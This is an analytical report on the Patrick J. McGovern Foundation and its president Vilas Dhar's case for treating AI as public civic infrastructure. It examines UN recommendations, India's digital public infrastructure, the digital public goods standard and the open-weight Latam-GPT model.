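# The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's case for public AI and open digital public goods

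## The foundation, its president and where they made the case

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation is a philanthropy in Boston with an endowment of about $1.5 billion. It makes grants for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science to charities, universities, newsrooms and public bodies, and its own engineers build software that it gives away. Its president, Vilas Dhar, argues that a handful of companies should not decide the course of AI alone. He wants governments to treat AI as "civic infrastructure", like water, power or roads, with duties to the public. This goal is more broadly called public AI, meaning AI systems, and the computing power and data behind them, that are open to public access, accountable to the public and maintained as a lasting public resource.

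### The money and the people

Patrick J. McGovern (1937–2014) made the foundation's fortune in computer magazines. He founded International Data Group (IDG), the publisher of Computerworld, PC World, Macworld and the *Dummies* manuals. As a teenager he borrowed a library book called *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* and then built a machine that played tic-tac-toe so well that nobody enjoyed playing it, according to the foundation's *The Legacy of Patrick J. McGovern*. In 2000 he and his wife, Lore Harp McGovern, pledged $350 million to a brain research institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

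China Oceanwide and IDG Capital bought IDG after McGovern's death, in a sale that closed in March 2017. The proceeds were to fund a new foundation for neuroscience and information technology, according to *China Oceanwide and IDG Capital announce agreement to acquire IDG*, a notice from the magazine publishers' association FIPP. The Boston Globe dates the foundation to 2017 and traces it to a gift from McGovern's estate. But in the announcement naming Dhar as its first president, carried by the trade site Novus Light, the foundation said it had given more than $280 million since 2015. That total included its giving to neuroscience.

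The foundation committed itself to AI, data science and their effects on society when it appointed Dhar. In 2021 it absorbed the Cloudera Foundation, the charitable arm of a Silicon Valley data company. The new staff mattered more than Cloudera's $9 million endowment, which was small next to McGovern's. Five people joined a foundation that then had 13 employees, and Dhar told the Globe that he meant to double the headcount by the end of the year. The McGovern Foundation said the enlarged team would help up to 100 nonprofits make better use of data, through short accelerator programs and partnerships lasting several years.

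In a January 2024 interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How A.I. Could Solve Humanity’s Biggest Problems*, Dhar compared the in-house group to "a tech company wholly owned by a philanthropy". Its first product helped newspaper editors reuse old investigative reporting. A second, not yet released, would help foundations check the finances of the organizations they fund. The foundation publishes this software free and as open source.

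The foundation also advises governments. In December 2025 it named one such project, an AI innovation centre in Trinidad and Tobago that serves the Caribbean. Dhar has called the foundation one of the primary advisers on AI policy to governments around the world. That claim is harder to check than the foundation's grants, which it lists by recipient, purpose and amount.

The foundation reported charitable spending of $73.5 million for 2024 and $75.8 million for 2025, or about 5 percent of its endowment a year. The total most often cited for it is $500 million, but sources differ on what that covers. Jeelani's interview for the Indian business daily Mint, *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race*, describes the sum as money deployed "specifically toward AI as public infrastructure". The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's own release, *As the World Races to Accelerate AI*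 (2025), presents it as all the foundation's grants over the past decade. Cheney's article for the development news site Devex, *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025), also treats it as total grantmaking.

The broader reading is almost certainly right. A decade of grants goes back to the foundation's neuroscience years, and even the recent lists include grants that nobody would call AI infrastructure. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), for example, lists $250,000 for Oxfam America's emergency relief in Gaza and the West Bank. The total is also approximate. The Chronicle reported $411 million in grants between 2017 and the start of 2024, and adding the next two years' announcements gives about $560 million. Perhaps the two counts use different definitions of a grant.

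Outside the foundation, Dhar served on the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, and he is the US government's nominated expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. He also contributes to advisory councils at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, at MIT Solve, which runs prize competitions for social ventures, and at OECD.AI, the AI policy platform of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *About President Vilas S. Dhar* also lists essays in TIME, Nature and The Wall Street Journal, and an online course on the ethics of generative AI that has reached more than 500,000 people.

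A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it on large amounts of text, images or other data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough to use. The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model and alter it, for example by training it further on questions from Kenyan maternity patients. Some companies keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, even if the developer does not publish the training data or code.

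### Where Dhar made the case

The early audiences were largely people in and around philanthropy. Dhar attended two meetings at Bellagio, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como in Italy. The first, in 2019, was on AI and philanthropy, and the second, in 2022, was titled "Towards a Theory of AI Practice". He described what he had learned from them to the centre's alumni network in about August 2023, when the network's bulletin devoted a special edition to the ethics and governance of AI. He feared that those who already hold power over AI would monopolize it, and said the Bellagio conversations had persuaded him that researchers and policymakers could not speak for everyone else. In the Chronicle interview of January 2024, he urged professional grantmakers to hire data scientists and share them with the charities they fund.

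Dhar addressed a general audience in a TEDxPaloAlto talk, "A New Code for AI", which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation posted on 19 March 2024. TEDx events are local conferences licensed by TED, and their talks are usually free to watch online. By then Dhar was also a member of the UN advisory body, which published its final report, intended for governments, in September 2024.

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of heads of government, companies and civil society groups. Public-interest AI was on the official agenda, and governments and funders used the summit to launch Current AI, a partnership to fund such work. Dhar gave two interviews later that year. One was with Politico, which is read by people who work in politics and policy in Washington. The other was with Context, which was the news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that works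 on media freedom and human rights. Context's *Q&A* ran before the charity's Trust Conference, where Dhar was due to appear. In it he praised governments that build open models themselves, citing Chile and India.

Dhar was next due to speak in India, on three panels at the government's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Jeelani's interview, published shortly before the summit, presented the case to Indian business readers. In it, Dhar discussed India's shortage of advanced chips, its large stock of public data and the private salaries that attract its AI scientists.

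The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, listed Dhar as a speaker at its 2026 Responsible AI Symposium (*Vilas Dhar*). That November, he was Nicol Turner Lee's guest on TechTank, a podcast from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank with readers in government and policy research. The episode, *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026), covered inclusion in AI and how to fund "AI for all".

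### What the UN body asked for, and what it got

The UN body was the most official of these settings and the one where Dhar spoke least for himself. The Secretary-General convened it in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity. Their final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), expresses a majority consensus, and members did not have to agree with every point, so no single recommendation in it proves what Dhar himself thought.

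The members started from two counts. They took seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7 statement and the Council of Europe convention, and found 118 countries that were party to none of them. And of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models, not one stood in a developing country. (The members conceded that this second count was only a proxy, since most such clusters lack the specialized chips that advanced AI needs.)

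To build capacity, they proposed a network of UN-affiliated centres that would provide trainers, computing time and training data. A research team in a country with few computers could use the network to adapt a model to local needs, test it in a controlled setting and send promising people on fellowships. The network would also train public officials.

A global fund would pay for part of this, using money and in-kind contributions from governments and companies. It would support shared computing, data sets, testing tools and a repository of models for the UN's development goals. The members deliberately kept the aim modest because they thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries the kind of computing that rich ones struggle to buy. They spoke of putting "a floor under the AI divide".

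Their third proposal in this group was a global framework for training data. It would set common definitions and standards for where training data comes from and how developers may use it, without creating new legal rights. To support data sharing, it would provide model agreements, regulated marketplaces for anonymized data, and data trusts, in which a steward holds data on behalf of the people it concerns. The remaining four recommendations were a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue among governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

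Governments have carried out two of the seven recommendations. According to the OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), the recommendations "provided inspiration" for the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in the same month as the report. The General Assembly then created the scientific panel and the dialogue in 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the appointment of the panel's 40 members at the India summit, the United Nations reported. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* programme lists the panel's first annual report directly after the opening ceremony. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.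 It is unclear whether Dhar took part. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, but the United Nations has scheduled one, which New York will host in 2027.

The capacity network is under way. Guterres said more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*).

The fund has moved more slowly. Member states asked Guterres for a paper on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, and he delivered it in 2025. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's commitments, lists that step as completed. In his speech at the India summit, which the United Nations published, he was still calling for the fund to be created, now with a target of $3 billion. That is twice the McGovern Foundation's endowment and about 40 years of its grants at the 2025 rate. The need remained that summer,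 when Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) still located most advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability in the United States and China.

It is unclear how far the data framework and the standards exchange have progressed. As for the AI office, the UN has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI and leads the work on financing.

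### Hosts and endorsers with grants from the foundation

Some of the organizations that gave Dhar a platform, or whose officials endorsed the foundation's work, also receive its money. Brookings received $500,000 in 2024 and $350,000 in 2025 for its AI Equity Lab. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, which published Context, received $750,000 in 2025 to help newsrooms in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa adopt AI. The National Fair Housing Alliance received $300,000 in 2024 for tools that test for racial bias where AI affects access to housing.

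In 2025 the foundation gave the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies $1 million to draw up blueprints for AI centres in countries that lack them, and gave the Aspen Institute $1.25 million for work on public understanding of AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, and Vivian Schiller of the Aspen Institute both endorsed the foundation's work in the release announcing that year's grants.

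## The argument for treating AI as civic infrastructure

In an interview with Imminent, the research centre of the translation company Translated, Dhar said that people usually describe AI as a product or an innovation, which leaves responsibility with the market. They expect lawsuits to deal with any harm and the market to correct systems that work badly. Dhar wants AI to be treated as civic infrastructure instead. People take for granted that a water system should be accountable to the public and that electricity should meet safety standards, and he thinks AI should carry the same kind of duties before anyone writes any code.

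Private companies could still build AI under this approach, but they would do so under "a greater authority", with standards that Dhar compares to zoning laws and environmental regulation. They might also have to bear a cost. Dhar added that civic infrastructure need not be the only model.

Public AI is a stricter standard. The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes the idea, explains what each of the three features requires. Public access takes more than publishing code, since language, distance and money also keep people out. Public accountability gives the public ultimate control, including the power to make developers change direction. Permanent public goods need lasting funding and protection from private owners who might restrict access. A company's chatbot that met every safety and fairness standard set by a government could count as civic infrastructure in Dhar's sense,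 but it would not be public AI, because the company could still raise the price or close the service.

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services. It doesn't have to involve AI or belong to the state. *A Deliberative Policy Ecology Approach* (2026), an article in the International Journal of Communication, treats DPI as a new name for older systems such as India's UPI, Brazil's Pix and Kenya's M-Pesa, which is a phone company's product.

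Dhar says ordinary regulation often just limits the worst excesses of a few technology companies. The Public AI Network compares regulation to brakes, which can slow AI down but cannot steer it. This comparison understates what regulation can do, since emissions limits changed the engines that carmakers designed. But it is harder to write a rule that gets companies to make a product none of them wants to make, such as a model for a language with few paying customers.

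Dhar sometimes uses "civic infrastructure" to mean more than public duties for private systems. He told Jeelani that India could shape a governance model "rooted in public investment, ownership, and multilateral engagement". An argument that justifies public duties for private systems may not justify public ownership.

### The argument in four premises

Dhar makes his case in pieces, for different readers. Put in order, it runs like this:

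1. Left to short-term profit, AI will displace workers, as Dhar told Jeelani, and it may gather ever more power and wealth in a few hands, as he warned in the Imminent interview.
2. Once people call AI infrastructure, they apply to it the duties they already attach to water, power and roads. Dhar made this point to Imminent.
3. Governments should therefore invest and build as well as regulate. Dhar told Imminent that they rarely make full use of their other tools, such as public financing, research and social policy. To Jeelani he spoke of creating a "public AI stack", a set of publicly backed layers on which entrepreneurs could build.
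4. Communities should be "architects and owners" of the technology, as he put it in Politico's *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar*.

### Profit, power and jobs

The first premise combines two claims, and the claim about concentration has better evidence. *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026) reports that companies made more than 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2025. That figure compares companies with universities and governments, so it does not show whether only a few companies made those models. On a panel summarized in Digital Watch's *How AI Drives Innovation and Economic Growth*, the economist Ufuk Akcigit argued that the bottom layer of AI fosters concentration because it needs so much computing power and talent. His fellow panelist Iqbal Dhaliwal presented evidence that established firms dominate innovation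 and that talent is moving from universities to industry.

Job displacement is less certain. Dhar says an employer can use AI to double output with the same staff or to maintain output with half of them. He expects employers in markets focused on short-term profit to cut staff. But which choice is more profitable depends on demand. A firm that can sell twice as much has a reason to keep its staff, while a call centre that receives a fixed number of calls has a reason to cut them.

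An employer can replace a clerk with a publicly owned model as easily as with a private one, so if jobs are the main concern, taxes, retraining and labour law may matter more than who owns the model. Dhar allows for this by including social policy among the government's tools. In *Reclaiming the Future from the Algorithm*, an episode of the leadership podcast What Next?, he said he feared that within ten years millions of people would feel "fully kicked out of a social contract". A public model would help them only if it also brought them income or a say, so the fourth premise matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests.

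### Is AI like a water system?

On the face of it, AI looks more like cars than like water. A house has one water main, but several companies compete to sell AI, their models change every few months, and a customer who dislikes one can often switch to another.

The Public AI Network argues that large models tend towards natural monopoly, a market in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. A developer must pay for computing, data, specialists and legal compliance before it earns anything. Feedback from users then improves the model, which helps the developer with the most users. The Network points to search engines, app stores and social media, where companies attracted customers, locked them in, and later raised prices or cut quality.

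This is plausible, but AI has not developed that way so far. *Public AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the example of DeepSeek R1. The developer of this Chinese model reached high capability with less computing power than many American labs use, then shared the model openly. As long as newcomers can still do that, no AI company has the power over its customers that a water company has.

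Much of what Dhar wants does not depend on AI being a monopoly. Safety rules, a right to question a system's decisions and consultation with the people it affects all make sense in a competitive market, just as carmakers compete and still have to meet crash standards. The comparison with water supports duties like these quite well. It gives much less support to public ownership, because the argument for public ownership depends mostly on a lack of competition.

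He also credits infrastructure with a better record than it has. He said communities have a say in the design of the roads that connect them, and "that's just how we build them". But American planners of the 1950s and 1960s drove highways through Black neighbourhoods whose residents had little say. In Flint, Michigan, officials switched a public water system to a new source in 2014, and lead from the pipes got into the drinking water. Everyone already called highways and water systems infrastructure, but somebody still had to enforce the duties that came with the name. Enforcement is harder with AI because the technology changes so fast. The Public AI Network quotes one report that compares regulating AI to drawing lines in a sandstorm.

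### What a government could build

Dhar's own comments in the Imminent interview complicate the third premise. He praised the private sector's capacity for innovation and called it "unrealistic" for public or multilateral bodies to innovate in technology at that speed and scale. He wants them instead to get faster at building social institutions, working together and governing AI. That is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves open what a government should build.

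Cost limits the options for public AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and companies seldom publish what one costs to train. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. That is more than the McGovern Foundation spends in a year, and leading models have become much more expensive since. India is developing a national pool of 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train models, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank that cites a KPMG report. Researchers, start-ups and public bodies in a country of more than 1.4 billion people would have to share them.

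Supporters of public AI usually argue that public bodies should not try to match commercial systems. *Public AI*, which summarizes a white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Open Future, divides AI into layers of computing, data and models, with applications on top. Most public projects will keep depending on a few chip and cloud companies, but they face fewer obstacles with data and models. A government could pay for good training data in neglected languages, develop small models for particular public tasks, adapt existing open models, or give open-source developers time on public computers.

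Some of this work has begun. David Menezes, a director at India's EkStep Foundation, told StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI* that his organization is trying to create public AI data platforms that any start-up, institution or government department could build on.

The same OECD article also calls for "capstone" models, which are large open models as close as possible to the frontier. Building them would draw governments back towards the expensive race the article advises them to avoid. Since most national efforts cannot compete at the frontier, it proposes that countries work together. It therefore criticizes "sovereign AI" strategies, in which each government treats AI as a national competition and measures success by the number of GPUs it acquires. By this reasoning, India's total of 38,000 chips is a poor measure of success unless we also know what the chips are for.

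A panelist identified only as Dean in Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Inclusion Innovation & the Future of AI* objected from the opposite direction. He saw a blind spot in dismissing frontier models as unnecessary, because they could create capabilities that nobody can yet imagine, especially for the Global South. If he is right, a ministry that settles for small models could save money but give its citizens a worse service. How much this matters depends on the task, since a model that advises a doctor on a rare disease may need to be at the frontier, while one that sorts clinic appointments does not.

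### The public option

Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, who the Public AI Network believes coined the phrase "public AI", want the government to build AI models. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes that the US federal government fund foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, and offer them as a public service alongside private ones. It compares this to a "public option" in health care, a government insurance plan that competes with private insurers. Companies would have to match or beat the public model on price, quality and ethical conduct. The public would also gain a say in choices such as whether to train on copyrighted works and how to share computing power when there isn't enough for everyone.

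Schneier and Sanders's plan is clearer than Dhar's about who decides and when. A public agency would make the decisions while it designs and trains the model. But the plan depends on the public model being good, because companies can ignore a model that falls far behind. Dhar's remark about what is unrealistic is therefore a bigger problem for Schneier and Sanders than for Dhar, who can accept private companies building AI under public duties.

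In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir describe a broader programme that would still be useful if the public model were mediocre. They define public AI to include utility-style regulation of private companies as well as publicly owned computing, data and models, and they expect nonprofits to do some of the building. They also want the government to recruit technical staff so that agencies rely less on contractors. They cite ARPANET, the US defence network that laid the foundation for the internet, as a precedent. But unlike ARPANET's builders, a public AI laboratory would have to catch up with several large commercial rivals.

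### Surveillance, and a tool for Argentine judges

A government that builds AI can also use it against its citizens. Dhar himself told Imminent that, without public accountability, governments can use AI to watch people more closely, to sentence defendants who cannot ask a human judge for reasons, and to score residents for food assistance or housing. Public ownership removes none of these dangers and may make them worse, because the state that ought to investigate an abuse is also running the system.

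So someone other than the builder must have the power to check. The Public AI Network suggests a public regulator or citizens' assemblies, and rights to contest automated decisions and opt out of AI services. These safeguards are reasonable in a country with working courts, but they offer little protection where the government ignores its courts. Dhar's case includes no separate answer for such places.

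Dhar's example of AI used well in government comes from Argentina, where DataGénero, an organization that works closely with the foundation, helps judges use AI tools to study patterns in cases of sexual abuse and domestic violence. Dhar says the tools help judges manage their caseloads and give an overview of how judges decide, so that people can look for bias. Comparing hundreds of similar rulings might reveal a pattern that a single ruling seldom would, such as one court dismissing complaints far more often than its neighbours.

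This use differs from the scoring Dhar warns about because the tools help people examine the court's own decisions. Dhar says that limited access to courts and cases lasting years are "no longer inevitable", but he gives no figures for time saved or bias found, so the example is weak evidence of results. If only judges can see the patterns, they have a useful management tool, but the public has no more oversight than before. Wider access would make the courts more accountable, but the records concern victims of abuse, whose privacy would then need stronger protection.

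### India's identity and payment systems

Dhar's larger example is India, which he called "the alternative case". He told Jeelani that the United States and the West focus on AI tools that people can see, like ChatGPT. He expects AI in India to be "invisible infrastructure" that makes whole systems work better, and he thinks the US could learn from India's experience with DPI. Dhar did not include China in this comparison, but Gateway House contrasts India's systems with both the closed ecosystems of the West and the state-monitored ones of China.

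The Sunday Guardian's *Decoding digital public infrastructure for India's future* lists the country's main systems: Aadhaar gives residents a digital identity, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money in real time, and the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture lets people share their data by consent. Each does one job that many services need. A bank can check a new customer through Aadhaar, and customers of different banks can pay one another through UPI, so a small firm can offer a financial service without building its own identity system and payment network. A public AI stack would extend this pattern to computing, data and models.

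India's systems reach many people, but critics dispute how public the systems are. Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025) describes how the government and the software industry opened state systems to private business under conditions particular to India in the 2010s. Dozens of other governments are now embracing the model without those conditions. On this account, India joined corporate and state power more than it found a path between them. SFLC.in's *DPI* adds that the system's layers remain largely closed-source despite India's commitments to open software, which makes the code hard for outsiders to inspect. Tech Policy Press' *India's digital infrastructure is going global* notes that the same platforms shape how the state tracks its population, and asks whether India is exporting an engine for development or "a new template of technocratic statecraft".

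Even if the payment system works perfectly, AI is a harder case. Both sides can check whether a payment arrived, but a model's advice on a crop disease can be wrong without anyone noticing. Dhar said that it should not matter to the person using an Indian public service whether AI runs it. He also told Imminent that people who encounter an AI system in daily life should be equipped to ask, "Is this right for me?" A farmer cannot ask that about a model she does not know is there. At the least, such a service would need a notice that it uses AI and somebody to complain to.

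### Communities as owners

The fourth premise is Dhar's answer to both corporate and state control. He told Politico that with investment in computing, data and, above all, talent, communities could build solutions to the problems they face every day. In the Imminent interview, he gave the example of a community whose barrier reef is at risk from rising seas. It needs the technical capacity to model the damage and someone, such as a chief, who can bring decision-makers together and ask what they would do with a better forecast.

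Dhar also pointed out that many communities in the Global South see data as a communal good, while privacy debates in the North centre on the individual. A health project could get consent from every patient and still offend a community that expected to decide together. He sees this as a reason to involve people before training starts, when they can still change what the model is for.

Helping to design a system is easier than owning it. A coastal village could own its measurements and a finished reef model, but it would still rent the computers. Its people would need time and training to take part, and a chief might not speak for everyone. Consultation also slows projects down, which conflicts with Dhar's desire for public institutions to move faster. The case for consulting people anyway rests partly on trust. A growing number of Americans use AI while reporting less trust, according to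 the episode list on TechTank's *Tech outlooks for 2026* page. Dhar's November 2026 conversation with Turner Lee for Brookings was about that mismatch.

Klosowski proposes a more concrete form of shared ownership for hospitals and universities. He wants public agencies to fund projects in which these institutions learn from one another's data while keeping control of their own records. This could help hospitals that may each see too few cases of a rare complication to study it alone. A university could lend spare computing capacity. A written agreement would set out what each partner gets back, whether computing time, access to the finished model or a share of the research money. Klosowski warns that an institution that pays for electricity and staff but gets little access to the results has little reason to keep taking part. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced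 an operations centre for its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers shared computing, data and models. Klosowski thinks the agency could test such arrangements there.

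## Open models and data as digital public goods

A developer who publishes a model's weights still has them, which makes AI unusually easy to share. Dhar's case relies on this. In 2025 he told Context that Latam-GPT, a Latin American language model, was "a digital public good", although it does not meet the formal definition of that term.

*The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* (Nordhaug, 2024) takes its definition of digital public goods from the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. To qualify, software, standards, data, AI systems and content collections must be open, comply with privacy and other applicable laws and best practices, do no harm, and help achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. Nordhaug heads the secretariat of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started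 in 2019. The Alliance has turned the definition into nine tests, called the DPG Standard, and keeps a registry of everything that passes. Each listing lasts one year, after which the Alliance reassesses the product.

Economists define a public good differently. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a UN University report (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), draws on Paul Samuelson's 1954 work, in which one person's use of a public good leaves no less for anyone else, and keeping people out is impractical or too expensive. Street lighting is the usual example, and model weights posted online come close. An open model built to write spam would be just as much a public good in this sense, but it would fail the DPG Standard.

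Running a model, unlike having a copy, requires a chip. A chip processing one person's question cannot process another's at the same time, and its owner can charge for access.

### The rule on training data

The developer of an open-weight model can keep its training data secret. The standard for open-source AI is stricter. The Open Source Initiative, which has long defined open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the code, and describe the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but can keep the data itself private.

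The DPG Standard goes further. Mirón Torres (2025) explains in *AI systems as digital public goods* that developers must release, under an open licence, all the data they used to train, validate and test the system. They must also document the model's weaknesses and unsuitable uses, and report how they tested for bias and security problems.

An expert group convened by the Alliance and UNICEF had recommended a softer rule, under which developers would publish as much data as possible and, where they could not publish everything, offer samples, synthetic data or a way to request access. Nordhaug defended the stricter rule partly for consistency. The Alliance lists a dataset only if its licence is fully open, and a weaker rule for AI would let developers avoid that requirement. Open data would also let a ministry that wants to adapt a crop model, for example, check whether the training data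 covers its region.

Few AI systems qualify as digital public goods. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the UN University, wrote in his foreword to the June 2026 report that the Digital Public Goods Alliance had not formally recognized any. By July, the Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three among its 243 digital public goods. When the Alliance launched a collection of goods for AI developers that October, it described the first entries as data infrastructure, semantic parsers, language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models.

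Stinckwich and colleagues want the Alliance to describe degrees of openness instead of applying a single pass-or-fail test, and to allow controlled access to sensitive data. They drew on interviews and a survey of only 37 people, but the problem they describe is real. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, so even a very useful maternity model trained on them can't become a digital public good.

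Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) answered for the Alliance in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that a system either is a digital public good or isn't. They conceded that this rule excludes some useful systems, and the Alliance is now reviewing it. A clear pass-or-fail rule does help a ministry that has no staff to audit models. It would probably be better to give controlled-access systems their own label than to broaden this one to include them.

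### Public and open are separate properties

A government can build a model and limit who uses it, while a company can give one away. Public control and openness therefore vary independently:

| | Anyone can download it | Access is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Public body in charge** | SEA-LION, Singapore's family of language models | US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, for researchers |
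| **Company in charge** | Meta's Llama 3.1 70B | OpenAI's GPT-4 |

The American example is a shared pool of resources rather than a single model, so it is less like the other three. It still shows that a public body can have good reasons to limit access, since it has only so many chips to share. By contrast, anyone can download Meta's Llama, but Meta alone decides what goes into the next version and whether to release it.

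Gimpel (2024), in *Toward public interest AI*, accepted that privacy or commercial interests can justify keeping some public-interest AI partly closed, but wanted publicly funded systems to be as open as possible. She also thought the public should hold controlling shares in companies built on public money, a much more radical proposal than open licensing.

### Latam-GPT

Dhar told Context that the Chilean government and its regional partners had "recently deployed" the first open-source large language model in Spanish. He presented it as an example of a government using public money to build something anyone can use.

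Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the Latam-GPT project, with support from the science ministry. The project presented the model in February 2026 and released the weights on 1 June, according to the language-model researcher vgaraujov in *Local Knowledge at a Price*.

Marca Chile (2026) puts the funding at close to $550,000, mainly from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT navigates the gap between regional aspiration and market realities* reports the same total, but with more from CENIA (about $300,000) than from CAF ($250,000).

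The computers belonged to technology companies. The team developed a first version of Latam-GPT on Amazon's cloud, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*, and the model now runs on Microsoft's. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to provide $250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). The credits are worth nearly half of the original budget.

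Latam-GPT is also an adaptation of a company's model, Llama 3.1 70B, which the team trained further on about 297 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from the region. The training data includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, Peruvian library records and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*.

Latam-GPT also uses a Meta licence, the Llama 3.1 Community License, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The licence permits commercial use, but Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page notes that developers must also follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Open-source AI must be free to use for any purpose, so Latam-GPT is open-weight rather than open-source. Dhar blurs this distinction by calling the model open source, as does Linna (2026) in *Chile launches open source AI model Latam-GPT*, on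 a European Commission site.

*LatamGPT*, a presentation by team member Florez (2026), lists the training dataset as open source, but the model card listed it only as coming soon. Even if CENIA published the dataset and did everything else right from here, Latam-GPT would still fail the DPG Standard, which covers all the training data, including whatever Meta used for the base model. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what that data contains, as Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT* points out about another model built on the same base.

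Dhar's description fits in the everyday sense, because Latam-GPT is free to download and people can build on it. But it was not available when he spoke, and it is neither open-source AI nor a digital public good by the Alliance's rules.

The Latam-GPT team released the model's weights without test results, so vgaraujov ran some tests. On more than 100,000 questions about Latin American food, wildlife, traditions and similar topics, Latam-GPT got 39.5 percent right and the original Llama 37.6 percent, as graded by another AI model. On a general reasoning test in Spanish, Latam-GPT scored 45.8 and Llama 61.5. Google's newer Gemma 4, less than half the size, scored 82.9 on the reasoning test but only 31.3 percent on the Latin American questions.

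The small local gain over Llama came with a large loss in general ability. The test questions also came from the Latam-GPT project, which might have favoured its own model. vgaraujov concludes that the regional text and the test questions may matter longer than the weights, which newer models will soon overtake. If so, the dataset is the most valuable thing CENIA can publish.

### Who can run an open model?

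Latam-GPT has about 70 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they need around 140 gigabytes of graphics-chip memory, so running the model would take at least two powerful 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. A rural clinic is free to download the model but lacks the hardware to run it. Stinckwich and colleagues found that respondents in countries less prepared for AI cared relatively more about free access, local languages and training.

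Openness can even widen the gap, because the companies with the most computers can make the most of free data. In July 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance warned that AI companies' crawlers were copying open projects on a huge scale, giving nothing back and leaving small teams of volunteers with larger hosting bills. vgaraujov sees big companies' use of free data as partly a benefit, because a dataset that every developer uses would teach every model about a Peruvian festival. That would help people in Peru who use those models, but it would not give them more control over the companies.

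*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that governments should pay for the computers and institutions that make open models usable. It cites LAION, a group that used public supercomputers and storage, as evidence that open projects with such backing can match private ones. It also disputes the view that open models will win without help, since far fewer people use them than use products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies can put their own models straight into search engines and office software. It says that more public investment is very unlikely to hurt.

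That last claim is too simple, because a government that spends money hosting a mediocre model can't spend it on something better. Users of open models also have some protection already. Featherless AI's *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0* (2026) lists a compressed version that needs about half the memory. If one hosting company raises its prices, a customer can take the same weights to another, which is impossible with GPT-4. Public hosting matters most where customers are too few or too poor for any company to serve.

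Smaller models would reduce the problem, and the Alliance favours models built for one task, which need less computing power and are easier to audit. Its experience with ordinary software is encouraging, as a study it published in November 2026 found 244 deployments of 18 digital public goods in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. But nearly 40 percent of the deployments were still pilots or being set up, and ordinary software usually needs far less computing power than a large model.

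### What the foundation pays for

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced $75.8 million across 149 grants for 2025, which would average about $509,000 each. But the listed amounts add up to about $63.4 million, or $426,000 each. The difference may pay for the foundation's own engineers and advisers, whose work the announcement also describes.

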